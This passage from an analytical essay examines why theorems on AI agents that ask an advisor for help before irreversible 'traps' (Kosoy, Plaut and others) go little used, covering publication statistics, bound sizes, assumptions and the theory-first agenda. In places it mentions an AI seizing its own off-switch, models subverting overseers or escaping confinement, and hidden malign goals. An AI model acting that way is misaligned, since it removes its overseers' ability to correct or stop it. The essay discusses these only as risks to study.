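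This is some evidence against the idea that alignment vocabulary is the main barrier, but it is not strong, because there is only one pair of papers and neither appeared in a main conference's proceedings. Maillard and colleagues might have found many more readers at ICML. Still, the pair suggests that good standing in the field and a few toy experiments are not enough by themselves to bring a theorem about traps into practice.

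### Safety papers at the main conferences

In 2026 researchers used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019, except those for NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. Working from titles and abstracts, the model labelled 2,328 papers, or 4.2 per cent, as AI safety and sorted them into 17 subjects.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, was the largest subject with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457. "Agent foundations", the label closest to Kosoy's programme, had 27, or 1.2 per cent of the safety papers and about one in every 2,000 accepted papers.

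Agent foundations also covers decision theory and the nature of goals, so these 27 papers are not a count of advisor theorems. Of the six papers in the table above, only Plaut, Zhu and Russell's was eligible, because the classification left out workshops, journals, preprints and COLT. The published totals do not show which label it received. A paper on online learning with a mentor could plausibly count as agent foundations, as scalable oversight (the supervision of systems that are hard for people to check, with 164 papers) or as ordinary learning theory outside AI safety.

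The yearly figures help explain the slow start. In 2019, when Kosoy's paper and the one by Maillard and colleagues came out, the model identified only 9 safety papers among 2,701 accepted papers. In 2026 it identified 999 among 11,979, even though the 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS. Almost everyone who now publishes on safety at these conferences therefore started after both papers had appeared.

Many of them also come from outside the circles in which Kosoy's work first appeared. A second pass over the full texts found links to listed safety organisations, training programmes or funders in five of the nine papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text was available. The method misses some links, such as a mentor thanked deep in an appendix, so the true share is higher, but the trend is still large enough to matter. Authors without such links have less reason to know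 what was on an alignment forum in 2017.

Practitioners can take an interest in a subject even when few papers on it appear at these conferences. The same classification found 9 papers on AI control, which looks for ways to get useful work out of a model that may be trying to subvert its overseers, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have researchers working on it. It found 5 on "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them. Ideas in these areas move between laboratories through reports, blog posts and people, and a theorem about advisors could in principle have spread the same way.

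### Forum and preprint archive before 2022

An older survey covers the period when most work of Kosoy's kind was on forums. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected 2,138 articles from the Alignment Forum and 707 alignment papers from arXiv, the main preprint archive for machine learning, along with blogs, books and transcripts. They used a language model to turn the title and abstract of each forum and arXiv article into a list of numbers, so that articles on similar topics had similar numbers. They then used a standard algorithm to group these articles into five clusters.

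The team looked at who had written the most in each cluster before naming it. The largest cluster was "alignment foundations", with 988 articles. Work in this cluster, and in those on human values and governance, tended to appear on the Alignment Forum. Work on aligning reinforcement learning agents, or systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models, tended to appear on arXiv. A few people wrote a disproportionate share of the foundations articles.

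One of these was "Diffractor", who had 44 articles in the cluster. Kosoy later identified Diffractor as first author on the robust regret bounds paper, so Diffractor is Alexander Appel. By 2022 he was therefore among the most prolific writers on alignment theory, but a search of conference proceedings would have missed nearly all of that work.

The split between the forum and arXiv is somewhat uncertain, because Kirchner and colleagues chose the number of clusters partly by judgement and describe the cluster names as putative. Their first collection also missed many recent arXiv papers, which made arXiv seem to fall behind the forum after 2019. They then trained a classifier to find the missing papers, and found that the number of alignment papers on arXiv had grown about as fast as the number of forum articles. The five clusters changed little after this correction.

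The two groups also had people in common. Stuart Armstrong was among the five most prolific authors in four of the five clusters. In the cluster on reinforcement learning agents, the leading authors included Russell, who would later work on advisor theorems with Plaut, and Pieter Abbeel, who had written about exploration with irreversible mistakes in 2012. The applied side therefore included people who knew well that some mistakes are permanent, so ignorance of the problem doesn't explain why their experiments didn't use the theorems.

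### How many people do this work

An annual survey of technical AI safety estimated that three full-time researchers worked on the learning-theoretic agenda in 2025. It named Kosoy, Appel and Gergely Szűcs, and listed six outputs. Most of what companies call alignment work consists of adjusting trained models by repeatedly correcting their outputs. The survey put the number of people doing this at more than 500 "in some sense", over 160 times as many as on the learning-theoretic agenda.

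The estimates are rough. The survey's compilers say they spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. Another organisation in the survey complained that the links to its three outputs were correct but the titles were invented. Such an error could change the count of six, but it is very unlikely to explain the difference between three people and several hundred.

Three also undercounts the people who work on advisors and traps. The survey put Plaut under "RL safety", a category with 20 to 70 people and 11 outputs, and Cohen under a category for theories of how powerful AI systems will behave, with 1 to 10 people. Researchers who prove closely related theorems therefore appear under three headings, only one of which has a name connected with Kosoy. Someone who looked under the learning-theoretic agenda for work on asking for help would miss most of what has come out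 since 2020.

A group this small cannot generate many citations. If all six outputs from 2025 had cited Kosoy's 2019 paper, it would have gained six citations that year, most of them from her own collaborators. Interpretability researchers publish hundreds of papers a year, so even a minor result there can collect dozens of citations from papers that mention it once and never use it. A fair comparison would use the share of papers on a problem that cite a result, but few papers study agents that ask for help in the presence of traps, and it is hard to define which ones count.

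Another difficulty is that most of what large teams at companies do evidently never becomes a paper, so what they read for it doesn't appear in any bibliography. The survey listed 18 outputs for more than 500 people at companies, 16 on training after the initial stage and 2 on training during it. For the learning-theoretic agenda, it listed two outputs per person.

### What these data can and cannot settle

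In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied the links between the two fields using co-authorship rather than citations, which they call a noisy and imperfect signal of how people receive an idea. Across 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences, 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field, and about 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two.

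Roytburg and Miller's results do not cover the advisor theorems. All six papers in the table fall outside their sample, because the twelve conferences do not include COLT, the period starts in 2020, and the ICML 2025 proceedings were not yet available. Their measure is still easy to apply to these papers. Kosoy wrote her 2019 paper alone and her 2025 paper with Appel, who belongs to the same programme, so by that measure neither paper connects the theory to anyone who runs experiments.

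Plaut comes closest to providing that connection. ML Anthology lists him as a co-author of two experimental papers from 2025, written with several people who did not work on the theorems. One tests whether the probabilities that chat models assign to multiple-choice answers predict which answers are correct. The other presents YRC-Bench, a benchmark for agents that learn to coordinate with experts. If a few people usually carry ideas from one community to another, Plaut's choice of projects may affect the future of these theorems more than another hundred citations would.

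Researchers can also arrive at similar ideas independently. After Kosoy and Appel worked out how to reason with sets of probability distributions, Cohen told Kosoy that they seemed to have been thinking along very similar lines and pointed her to his paper on pessimism. She replied that she had been moving in this direction since 2016. After reading part of the paper, she concluded that the two projects were very different, because his used pessimism to avoid traps and hers dealt with the failure of realizability. Cohen agreed that they were proving different things but thought their agents chose actions in a similar way.

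Later, Cohen proposed that an agent that imitates people should ask for help whenever plausible models disagree about what a person would do. Kosoy commented that this was exactly the method in her paper on delegation. Cohen knew of that paper, since he had cited it in 2020, but it is still hard to tell how much he took from it and how much he would have reached anyway through his own work with Hutter. It would be even harder to trace such influence on a company engineer who has never written about the subject.

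The same uncertainty applies to experiments. One group has trained simulated robots to recognise irreversible states and ask for help if they enter one, which reduces how often a person has to step in. This clearly resembles delegation, but anyone who has to keep freeing stuck robots has a good reason to invent such a method without reading any learning theory, and Clouse described agents that ask for help as early as 1997. One could credit the experiment to a theorem only if it used something specific to that theorem, such as Kosoy's rule for discarding unlikely hypotheses or the distance check that Plaut and colleagues use.

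Practitioners can also learn of a result without citing it in a paper. When Cohen posted his work on pessimism, Rohin Shah replied with a summary that he planned to include in the Alignment Newsletter, which circulated among safety researchers. Shah now works on safety at Google DeepMind. At least one person at a leading laboratory has therefore known of a theorem about deferring to a mentor since 2020, and understood it well enough to explain it. If he and his colleagues have not used it, lack of awareness cannot be the reason.

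## The view that the results cannot be used as they stand

People who build AI agents may ignore the theorems about traps and advisors because they can learn nothing from them about their own systems. If so, publicizing the theorems more widely would not help much, because even an engineer who understood every proof would have no procedure to implement and no number to rely on. The arguments for this view concern the size of the bounds and the assumptions behind them.

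### The bounds at realistic sizes

Kosoy follows her main theorem with a corollary that holds whichever hypothesis is true. It limits regret per step to

C · (N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (B + 1) · α)^(1/4),

where N is the number of hypotheses, A the number of actions, ε the advisor's minimum chance of acting optimally, B the measure of what a non-fatal error can cost, and 1/α the planning horizon. She does not work out the constant C. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so regret per step can never exceed 1, and a bound of 1 or more is vacuous, meaning that it rules nothing out.

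With 10 hypotheses, 10 actions, ε = 0.1, B + 1 = 10 and C = 1, the product in the brackets, without α, is 10⁶ × 2.30 × 20 × 10, or about 4.6 × 10⁸. The bound is therefore vacuous until the horizon exceeds about 460 million steps, which is 15 years at one action per second. With 100 hypotheses, the threshold is about 9 × 10¹⁴ steps, or 29 million years.

Past the threshold, the bound improves slowly because of the fourth root. Reducing it from 1 to 0.1 takes a horizon 10,000 times longer, or 4.6 trillion steps with 10 hypotheses. Doubling C multiplies all of these horizons by 16. Ten hypotheses is also very few, since ten independent yes-or-no questions about an environment, such as whether a particular folder has a backup, already give 1,024 combinations and a threshold of about 1.6 × 10²¹ steps.

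Kosoy's limit on delegations is less discouraging, at least as a proportion of steps. At a horizon of 4.6 trillion steps, again with the constant set to 1, the agent has at most a 20 per cent chance of delegating more than about 8 million times, or roughly twice per million steps. A person who answered one delegation every ten seconds would still need about 11 working years to answer 8 million.

Plaut and colleagues prove a bound on average regret that shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms, where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions of the state space. The bound reaches 0.1 after 10⁶ steps in 2 dimensions and after 10²² steps in 10. In 10 dimensions, halving it takes about four million times as many steps. The limit on how often the agent asks for help has the same exponent, so after 10²² steps it still allows a request on one step in ten.

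The omitted factors increase the number of steps further. The full bound also contains the smoothness constant L, the VC dimension d, the logarithm of T and the term 1/σ, which reflects how concentrated the inputs may be. If L, d, σ and the hidden constant are all 1, the 2-dimensional figure rises from a million steps to about 2 × 10¹⁵. Language models typically represent a passage of text with thousands of numbers. The differences that matter for safety may occupy far fewer dimensions, but probably more than two.

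### Assumptions that fail for a language-model agent

Kosoy's theorem requires finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, and the number of actions appears in the bound. An agent that manages a company's files and email might write messages of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, which gives it 10⁵⁰⁰ possible actions. A developer could get around this by treating "send" and "don't send" as the only actions. The list of hypotheses is harder to shorten, because one of them would have to describe correctly how the company's software and staff respond to everything the agent might do. Plaut, Zhu and Russell call a finite set of possible environments unrealistic in many real-world settings.

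Even with such a list, the agent would have to compute a posterior, the updated probability of each hypothesis after every observation, and would need an optimal policy for each hypothesis. Plaut and colleagues object that computing the posterior is intractable without strong assumptions. A language model doesn't contain a table of these probabilities that a developer could read.

The alternative that Plaut and colleagues offer also requires a lot of computation. Their algorithm keeps a weight for every policy in a "cover", a finite set of policies that approximates the whole class. By a standard result that Plaut, Zhu and Russell use, a class of VC dimension d has a cover of at most (41/e)^d policies, where e is the permitted error. The class of linear rules with nine inputs has VC dimension 10, so with a permitted error of one in a million, the bound for even this simple class is about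 10⁷⁶ policies.

Both approaches also assume that the agent observes the complete state. The office agent sees the text in front of it, but not the files it hasn't opened or what a colleague meant by an ambiguous request. Its designers could define the state as everything the agent has seen so far, but then no state would occur twice, and the agent would depend entirely on judging which histories are similar.

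Plaut and colleagues' agent makes that judgement by computing exact distances. In text, a tiny difference can have large consequences. If two delete commands differ by one character, one may remove a temporary folder and the other a whole disk. Plaut and colleagues reply that a suitable encoding would place such cases far apart, and that the agent doesn't need the encoding, only the distance to the nearest relevant case. But they compare knowing that distance to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector, one that always recognises inputs unlike those seen before, and acknowledge that building one remains a major open problem.

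The most demanding assumption is probably that Kosoy's advisor never enters a trap. People who approve hundreds of requests a day make mistakes, and her algorithm can amplify them. Its safety check passes any action that the advisor has some chance of taking under every surviving hypothesis, however small that chance is. Suppose a tired administrator deletes the wrong database once in 10,000 times, and the agent's hypotheses reflect this. The deletion then passes the check. If the agent draws a false hypothesis under which the deletion looks optimal, it deletes the database without asking the advisor.

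Plaut and colleagues allow a bad mentor, but the mentor must follow a fixed policy from a known class, which excludes someone who answers differently when tired. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if nobody can supply a mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI for the task.

An advisor who is safe when working alone may also be unsafe when taking over from an AI. One reader of Kosoy's agenda gave the example of an agent that hands over control halfway through building a nuclear reactor that the advisor doesn't understand. Kosoy agreed that this was a real problem and proposed that the advisor keep a diary of their reasoning, so that the agent would have to explain its plans too when imitating the advisor. Language-model agents already write out plans in ordinary language, but her theorem does not cover this arrangement.

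The researchers who proved the theorems would not dispute most of this. Plaut and colleagues write that their algorithm is "not ready for practical usage" and that their bounds are only barely sublinear when the state space has many dimensions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell's ICML 2025 slides list applications to reinforcement learning and language models as future work.

### Loose bounds and good algorithms

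A regret bound limits how badly an algorithm can do but doesn't predict how well it will do in a typical case, and the difference can be very large. In the example with actions *a* and *b*, Kosoy's agent delegates once and never loses any reward. For this example N = 2, A = 2, B = 0 and ε can be just below 1. With C = 1, her bound is vacuous up to a horizon of about 133 steps. At 10,000 steps it still allows a loss of 34 per cent of the available reward, and it doesn't fall to 1 per cent until about 13 billion steps.

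The guarantee is loose partly because Kosoy makes it cover the least favourable hypothesis. She first bounds regret averaged over the hypotheses, then multiplies by N. If the ten hypotheses really are equally likely, the average is a reasonable measure of the regret to expect. Without the multiplication, the threshold in the first example falls from 460 million steps to about 46,000, or 13 hours at one action per second.

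*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) reports a small experiment on a related algorithm, which replaces the mentor with the option to abstain. The agent has a ready-made policy that works well on familiar inputs. At each step it either follows this policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, or abstains and earns 0. It always abstains on inputs too far from the familiar ones. It divides the remaining inputs into small regions and follows the policy in each region until the evidence shows that it is harmful there.

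Liaw and Plaut ran simulations of up to 500,000 steps in which each input was a single number. In the most dangerous scenario, the policy's reward fell steadily with distance from the familiar point, and extreme inputs were common. A standard bandit algorithm explored recklessly and did extremely badly. The cautious algorithm learned where to follow the policy and avoided catastrophic losses.

The algorithm's regret bound would not have predicted this result. With the hidden constant set to 1, the bound at 500,000 steps allows an average loss of more than 4 per step, while an agent that always abstained would lose at most 1. The bound falls below 1 per step only after about 500 million steps. Rejecting the algorithm because of its bound would have been a mistake, at least in this simulation.

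The test was easy, though, because the rewards met the smoothness assumption by construction and the inputs had one dimension. Liaw and Plaut describe the simulations as basic and leave rigorous experiments for later. A loose bound is also not evidence that an algorithm works well. Someone has to run the algorithm on a realistic problem to find out, and Kosoy's paper contains only definitions and proofs. The reply about worst cases therefore removes one reason to dismiss these algorithms but doesn't give practitioners a reason to adopt them.

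### What a theorem offers besides a number

Impossibility results can be informative for problems of ordinary size. Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that a few queries are not enough in general. Their proof divides an interval of inputs into unrelated sections. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds, 1,000 queries and L = 1. In at least nine rounds out of ten, the agent faces a section it has never asked about, and it guesses wrong half the time. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000. After some 450,000 wrong guesses, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor's is 100 per cent.

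Real environments are seldom this difficult. But the example gives a developer a reason to check whether the safe choices follow a pattern that an agent can learn, before allowing the agent one question per thousand decisions.

The positive theorems also suggest designing systems to ask for help when an input is unfamiliar. Plaut, Zhu and Russell note that an ordinary out-of-distribution score could replace their distance calculation, and many methods produce such scores. An engineer could combine one of these methods with a trained model and a human supervisor without computing a cover or knowing L.

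The proofs are more specific than the general advice to ask when unsure. The agent should compare a new input only with cases in which the mentor chose the action the agent now proposes, whereas an ordinary novelty detector compares it with everything in the training data. The agent should also ask more readily if it will run for longer. In 2 dimensions, Plaut and colleagues set the distance threshold for asking at 0.1 for a run of a thousand steps and 0.01 for a million. An engineer would have to find the right scale by experiment, but would know from the theorem to lower the threshold for longer runs.

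Kosoy's algorithm suggests a different rule, under which the agent consults a person when plausible models disagree about whether a careful person would ever take the action. Much of an agent's uncertainty is harmless by this standard and needs no question. A developer could approximate her list of hypotheses with several trained models, but would lose the guarantee. When Rohin Shah asked her whether delegation was any safer than having a person review every action, she replied that the current version was more or less a way of doing the same thing with fewer reviews. Companies already ask people to approve their agents' actions, so even this version would be useful to them if it worked.

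The view therefore explains well why deployed systems don't use these algorithms, but it does not explain why so few experimenters have borrowed the problem statement. Building a test with permanent errors and a limited number of questions requires neither a finite list of hypotheses nor a perfect advisor.

### The price of relaxing the assumptions

Researchers have relaxed most of the assumptions separately, but relaxing one has usually meant accepting a restriction elsewhere. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, for example, does not assume full observation, but Kosoy added that assumption when she weakened the demands on the advisor.

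In a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, she explained that she starts with as many simplifying assumptions as she needs, as long as some of the core difficulty remains, and relaxes them once she has a solution. She added that a later proposal, HTDL, assumes even less about the advisor than her work on delegation.

The finite list of hypotheses is also avoidable. Plaut and colleagues do without one, but this introduces the exponent that makes 10 dimensions so demanding. Appel and Kosoy relax realizability by using sets of probability distributions, which requires a lower standard for the agent.

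Kosoy also doubts that an agent needs an explicit list. She uses "prior" to mean, roughly, whatever probability distribution gives the algorithm its best regret bound, so a neural network could have one without anybody writing it down. This makes the theory easier to reconcile with deep learning. But a developer who can't inspect the prior can't check whether it gives the real environment a reasonable probability, and so can't tell whether the bound applies.

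The amount of computation required may be the least fundamental obstacle. Plaut and colleagues point to existing techniques that avoid constructing a cover explicitly. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), which cites Kosoy's agenda, addresses how much computation is needed for a simpler class of problems in which states do not change.

Some recent work allows for experts who make mistakes. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies a system that can buy an expert's answer and learn to correct it. Its regret bound has separate terms for estimating the risk of acting without an answer, estimating the risk after buying one, and learning from the responses. The terms for bought answers grow with the number of purchases instead of the total number of rounds, T, and the number of dimensions multiplies the bound without entering the exponent of T. This rate is far better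 than Plaut and colleagues', but it applies to a different problem, online deferral, where each case is usually a separate question, so a wrong answer doesn't ruin later ones.

The agent doesn't need the mentor if it can always abstain safely. This is true of a program that drafts emails, but a car in fast traffic can't simply stop. Liaw and Plaut also assume that inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution and that the algorithm is told how quickly rewards can change and how noisy they are. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret if every input is very far from the familiar ones. Their model also has no true traps, because the agent can make up for any single loss if it runs for long enough.

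For language-model agents, the assumption most worth relaxing may be that the agent starts out knowing nothing. Plaut and colleagues' agent has to ask its mentor questions across the entire state space. They expect that an initial set of recorded examples would remove this need and could improve the bounds significantly. A language model has already learned from vast amounts of text, and a company often has years of records of what its staff did in similar situations. No bound in their paper accounts for such data, and one that did would depend on how closely the records resemble the situations the agent later encounters.

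## The view that theory must come first and practice later

Under Kosoy's plan, engineers start building an aligned AI only after theorists have solved a list of basic problems about agents, so she does not take the lack of applications as a sign that her work has failed. She set out the learning-theoretic agenda in 2018, revised it in 2023 in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, and defended it that December in an interview with Will Petillo. In 2023 she wrote that most of the work on these problems still lay ahead. If she is right, practitioners have no reason to use the theorems about advisors yet.

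### The argument

Together, the three sources give an argument with five premises and a conclusion:

1. The most dangerous AI systems will be agents that build detailed models of the world and use them to plan. Defending against them will take AI of comparable power, so a harmless but weak system doesn't solve the problem.
2. Human values are a small target. Trial and error can produce a very capable agent, as evolution did, without hitting that target.
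3. Once a failure can kill everyone, nobody gets a second trial.
4. Without a theory, experiments on present systems do not show how much stronger systems, or systems with different algorithms, will behave.
5. Algorithms are mathematical objects, so researchers can study powerful agents before anyone is able to build one.
6. Theorists should therefore first work out what an aligned agent is and which algorithms would provably be one. Engineering comes afterwards.

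Kosoy compares a guarantee to a proof in cryptography, which shows that a protocol is secure if certain mathematical conjectures hold, but doesn't cover a user who chooses their birthday as a password. A guarantee would still leave uncertainty, but people could debate a short list of assumptions instead of a long chain of informal steps, any of which might contain a mistake. In 2018 she wanted the theory to produce a numerical estimate of risk. Some of the inputs, such as facts about human brains, would come from experiments and carry cautious margins of error. She also allowed for unproved tricks in the finished system, provided that their failure would make the AI weaker than intended rather than misaligned.

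Kosoy wants the theory to cover every important aspect of agency, which is why so much of the agenda looks remote from safety. She argues that if nobody understands some aspect, an AI either lacks it and is probably too weak to protect anyone, or has it for reasons its designers can't explain and will probably miss the small target of alignment. The second claim assumes that an unexplained part of the system is likely to ruin the result. That is plausible for a system nobody can correct afterwards, but Kosoy does not prove it.

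Her 2023 plan has four stages: solve the foundational problems, refine a specific proposal for an aligned AI, answer the questions outside computer science, and build the system. In the second stage, the proposal would start as an informal model, then become a toy model, which is rigorous but makes unrealistic assumptions, and then a "semi-realistic" one. The advisor theorems are toy models on this scale. Her example of a semi-realistic model is a design that people could build if all work on AI capabilities stopped and they had 100 years.

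She described three ways the finished theory might reach real systems. Theorists could combine it with a future theory of deep learning to prove things about neural networks. They could use it to invent algorithms that replace deep learning. Or engineers could work by analogy, as they did with deep Q-learning, a neural-network version of a simpler method that does have theoretical guarantees.

The first two would clearly take a long time, but analogy need not. Researchers developed deep Q-learning without waiting for a theory of deep learning, and an engineer could likewise imitate a delegation rule today. So "too early" doesn't explain well why so few people have tried a rough copy, though it is a good explanation of why nobody has a guarantee for a deployed agent. Kosoy told Petillo that her kind of research had little contact with experiments. She hoped to set up an experimental group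 to work alongside her but had not got around to it, and she thought the field needed more theorists first.

### Whether experiments carry over

Kosoy explains the need for theory with a comparison to climate change. Physicists know why carbon dioxide warms the planet, so they can forecast temperatures outside the range anyone has measured. If they had only a correlation between carbon dioxide and temperature, people could keep arguing about whether something else was responsible for the warming. She thinks AI researchers have only correlations of this kind. A trend in the behaviour of AI systems may stop holding at a point nobody has reached, or developers may switch to a new algorithm to which the old measurements don't apply.

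In at least one case, though, developers extrapolate successfully without much theory. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites work from 2020 and 2022 that found precise power laws relating a language model's prediction error to its size and the computing power used to train it. Researchers still lack a mechanistic explanation of these laws, which describe prediction error rather than alignment. The same agenda lists jumps in capability among the things researchers observe but have no concise theory to predict. It also includes the question of whether a simple scaling law could forecast the size at which models start to conceal goals of their own, on which AISI knows of no earlier work. Kosoy's fourth premise is therefore too strong as a general rule, but nobody has refuted it for alignment, the property she cares about.

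*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) argues the opposite, that alignment is a machine learning problem and abstract work disconnected from actual machine learning systems won't solve it. Kosoy would still like experiments to supply phenomena for theorists to explain, and theorists to suggest which experiments to run. But she thinks theory has fallen behind in alignment, so the next researcher would contribute more to theory.

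All this assumes that there is a theory of intelligence to find. In 2018 Kosoy argued that intelligence is a more natural concept than Rococo architecture, for which she conceded that nobody expects a tractable theory. Her evidence was that humans evolved to solve prehistoric problems but landed on the moon, which would be a strange coincidence if the brain were only a set of tricks for those problems. One reader suggested a middle position, in which intelligence consists of many separate innovations that each help a little across a fairly broad range of tasks. Kosoy found this plausible but guessed that only a few of the innovations matter for the broad outline. If many of them matter, the theory could take far longer to build and might leave out most of what makes a real system work.

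### Byrnes's objection

In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Steven Byrnes also wants proofs but doubts that they will come the way Kosoy expects. He says some researchers start with an algorithm that could plausibly become very capable, such as a deep neural network or a model of the brain, and ask how to make it safe, while Kosoy starts with a property that would make an AI safe and looks for an algorithm that provably has it. Byrnes grants that the two approaches could lead to the same result, since anyone who proves something useful about an algorithm can then call that the desired property.

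Byrnes is bothered by how little Kosoy's proofs need to address specific ways an AI could fail. Safety researchers worry, for example, that a capable AI would take control of its own off-switch, because being switched off would stop it from achieving its goal. Under Kosoy's approach, one would choose an objective on which seizing the switch scores badly, prove that the AI's regret is low, and conclude that it will leave the switch alone. Byrnes finds this suspiciously easy, because he thinks an AI capable of inventing new concepts has to choose which ideas to pursue, much as a video game player chooses moves. It would then have goals even while it was learning, and a working off-switch might interfere with them. He suspects that nobody could prove a regret bound for such a system without first addressing these failures directly.

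Kosoy answered that a proof in cryptography also covers every possible attack without listing them, and that such proofs take a lot of work. She agreed with Byrnes about systems that choose their own thoughts and said she was trying to formalise this. She added that hidden goals appear in her framework as malign hypotheses, which are hypotheses in the agent's prior that describe an agent with bad aims.

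Byrnes also thought she was assuming that future AI will work by updating probabilities over a list of hypotheses. She replied that her claim is about how well an algorithm performs, regardless of how it works internally. In her view, a reinforcement learning algorithm is reasonable only if its Bayesian regret vanishes in the limit relative to some natural prior. She believes deep reinforcement learning meets this condition, although theorists can't yet describe the prior or say how fast the regret shrinks.

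Bayesian regret is regret averaged over the possible environments, each weighted by its prior probability. Take the two environments in which the wrong choice between *a* and *b* is fatal, and suppose there is no advisor. Let w be the prior probability of the first environment, where *a* is safe, and let w be at least 1/2. The best an agent can do is play *a* for ever. It loses nothing in the first environment and about 1 per step in the second, so after T steps its Bayesian regret is

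w·0 + (1 − w)·T = (1 − w)T.

With w = 0.99, the agent loses 1 per cent of the available reward on average, however long it runs. The loss per step vanishes only if w approaches 1. Kosoy's claim therefore implies that, where there are traps and nobody to ask, a reasonable agent already knows almost for certain which actions are fatal. A language model may well have learned from its training text not to wipe a company's only database, but a developer would have to check this for each danger.

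It is also easy to find a prior under which an algorithm looks good, such as one that is certain of an environment that suits the algorithm. Kosoy is aware of this, having told a reader in 2018 that a class containing a single environment is trivially learnable, so she specifies a *natural* prior. But the claim is hard to test until someone says what makes a prior natural.

Her reply is a good defence of regret bounds as a goal, but it doesn't show that anyone can prove a useful one for a neural network. On this point she and Byrnes are closer than they first appear, because most of the difficult work remains on either view. He expects the proof to require a long discussion of strange failures, and she expects to have to keep malign hypotheses out of the prior.

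A reader of the 2018 essay raised a more basic doubt about whether any algorithm designed to be nearly optimal across a broad class of environments could safely make decisions on the scale of nuclear war, a disaster that humanity has avoided by thinking ahead. The reader argued that if an agent using posterior sampling gives a 5 per cent probability to a world in which nuclear war is beneficial, it has a 5 per cent chance of starting one each time it draws a hypothesis. Kosoy thought a sensible agent would first discard or heavily discount that hypothesis. She was looking for a formal assumption under which agents learn about each trap before they reach it, but admitted that the question needed a lot more thought.

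### The objection from time

A plan that begins with foundations needs years. In December 2023 Kosoy told Petillo that AI capable of posing an existential risk was probably still "multiple decades" away, and called forecasts of ten years or less for human-level AI a little extreme. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, now gives very different dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of AI beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. (Kosoy ended her 2023 post with "See you all in 2028!" and a footnote that read "I hope...")

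The forecast could be wrong. Before this update, even the author who expected such AI soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and the main evidence for the change is an estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at one laboratory. But even if the forecast is five years too early, Kosoy's plan is probably still too slow unless its pace increases considerably.

She also told Petillo that some warning signs would be obvious, such as AI systems escaping their confinement and hacking computers, but that she expected to see them only when it was almost too late. If she is right, there would be no time to finish the theory after such signs appeared.

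Other researchers have changed their plans. MIRI, which funded some of Kosoy's early work, turned to outreach and policy because its leaders thought there was too little time to develop the theory. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey reports that Anthropic's team is moving away from trying to explain neural networks fully and towards safety work that can be useful within 18 months. A complete explanation had proven difficult, and work on tools that translate a network's internal activity into text was progressing better. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on these tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

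Kosoy answers the policy argument by saying that delaying AI only gives people more time, and someone still has to decide how to use it. She would probably call the monitoring tools a patch. In the interview she said that companies adjust their systems until a problem goes away, and that this works until a problem is catastrophic or nobody knows how to fix it. She may be right about that, but her plan has no dates, and a team with 18 months needs something it can use in that time.

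### Proofs by AI

Theory may no longer take as long as it did. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, on 18 October 2026. A version in the proof-checking language Lean followed the next day. In November Anthropic published a new quantum algorithm, found by one of its internal models, for certain problems about lattices, which some modern encryption relies on. The Cryptography Incident Review Group assessed it in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026). Anthropic's result is closer to what Kosoy's agenda needs, because it is a new algorithm together with a proof of how fast it runs.

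In a comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory (a theory of how neural networks learn), called Kosoy's agenda underrated and predicted that its status would rise. He wrote that people like to talk about automating alignment research, but few are thinking about what the automated researchers should do, and that solving Kosoy's problems might be one of their main tasks. Another reader found the agenda attractive but thought this style of safety work overrated compared with agendas that rely on automating research, without saying which. Murfet's praise is some evidence that mathematicians outside the group take the work seriously, though he is a theorist himself and hoped to combine his approach with Kosoy's. *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* is favourable to research that starts from Hutter's idealised agent, and places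 it about halfway between MIRI's way of thinking and that of machine learning researchers. But it warns that connecting this research to real systems often takes a lot of work.

How much AI provers help depends on which part of the work is slow. Mathematicians had a precise statement of the local smoothing conjecture 35 years before it was proved. Much of Kosoy's agenda has no such statement yet. For example, she wants a "frugal universal prior", rich enough to describe a great variety of environments while still allowing efficient learning. Nobody can prove that a prior has this property until someone defines the property.

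The comments on the 2023 post include a small example. Kosoy had conjectured conditions under which an agent's behaviour determines what it values. A reader asked whether one could slightly change the value of outcomes the agent never brings about, such as a weird position in Go, without changing its best strategy. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture as stated was "obviously false" and suggested several repairs. Another reader then posted a different counterexample. The fault was in the statement of the conjecture, which no skill at proving theorems could have fixed. But an AI that found such counterexamples within minutes could let a theorist try hundreds of definitions instead of a few. The reply from AI-produced proofs is therefore reasonable, as long as people (or AI systems they trust) can judge which definition captures what they meant by "aligned", since a proof checker can't.

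Kosoy counts delegating alignment research to AI as one possible strategy for solving the technical problem, alongside having AI learn human values. An AI that can develop a theory of agents can presumably also help build stronger agents, and companies have more reason to use it for that. Kosoy's order, theory before practice, would hold only if developers spent much of that research capacity on theory and waited for the result.

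### What would count against the view

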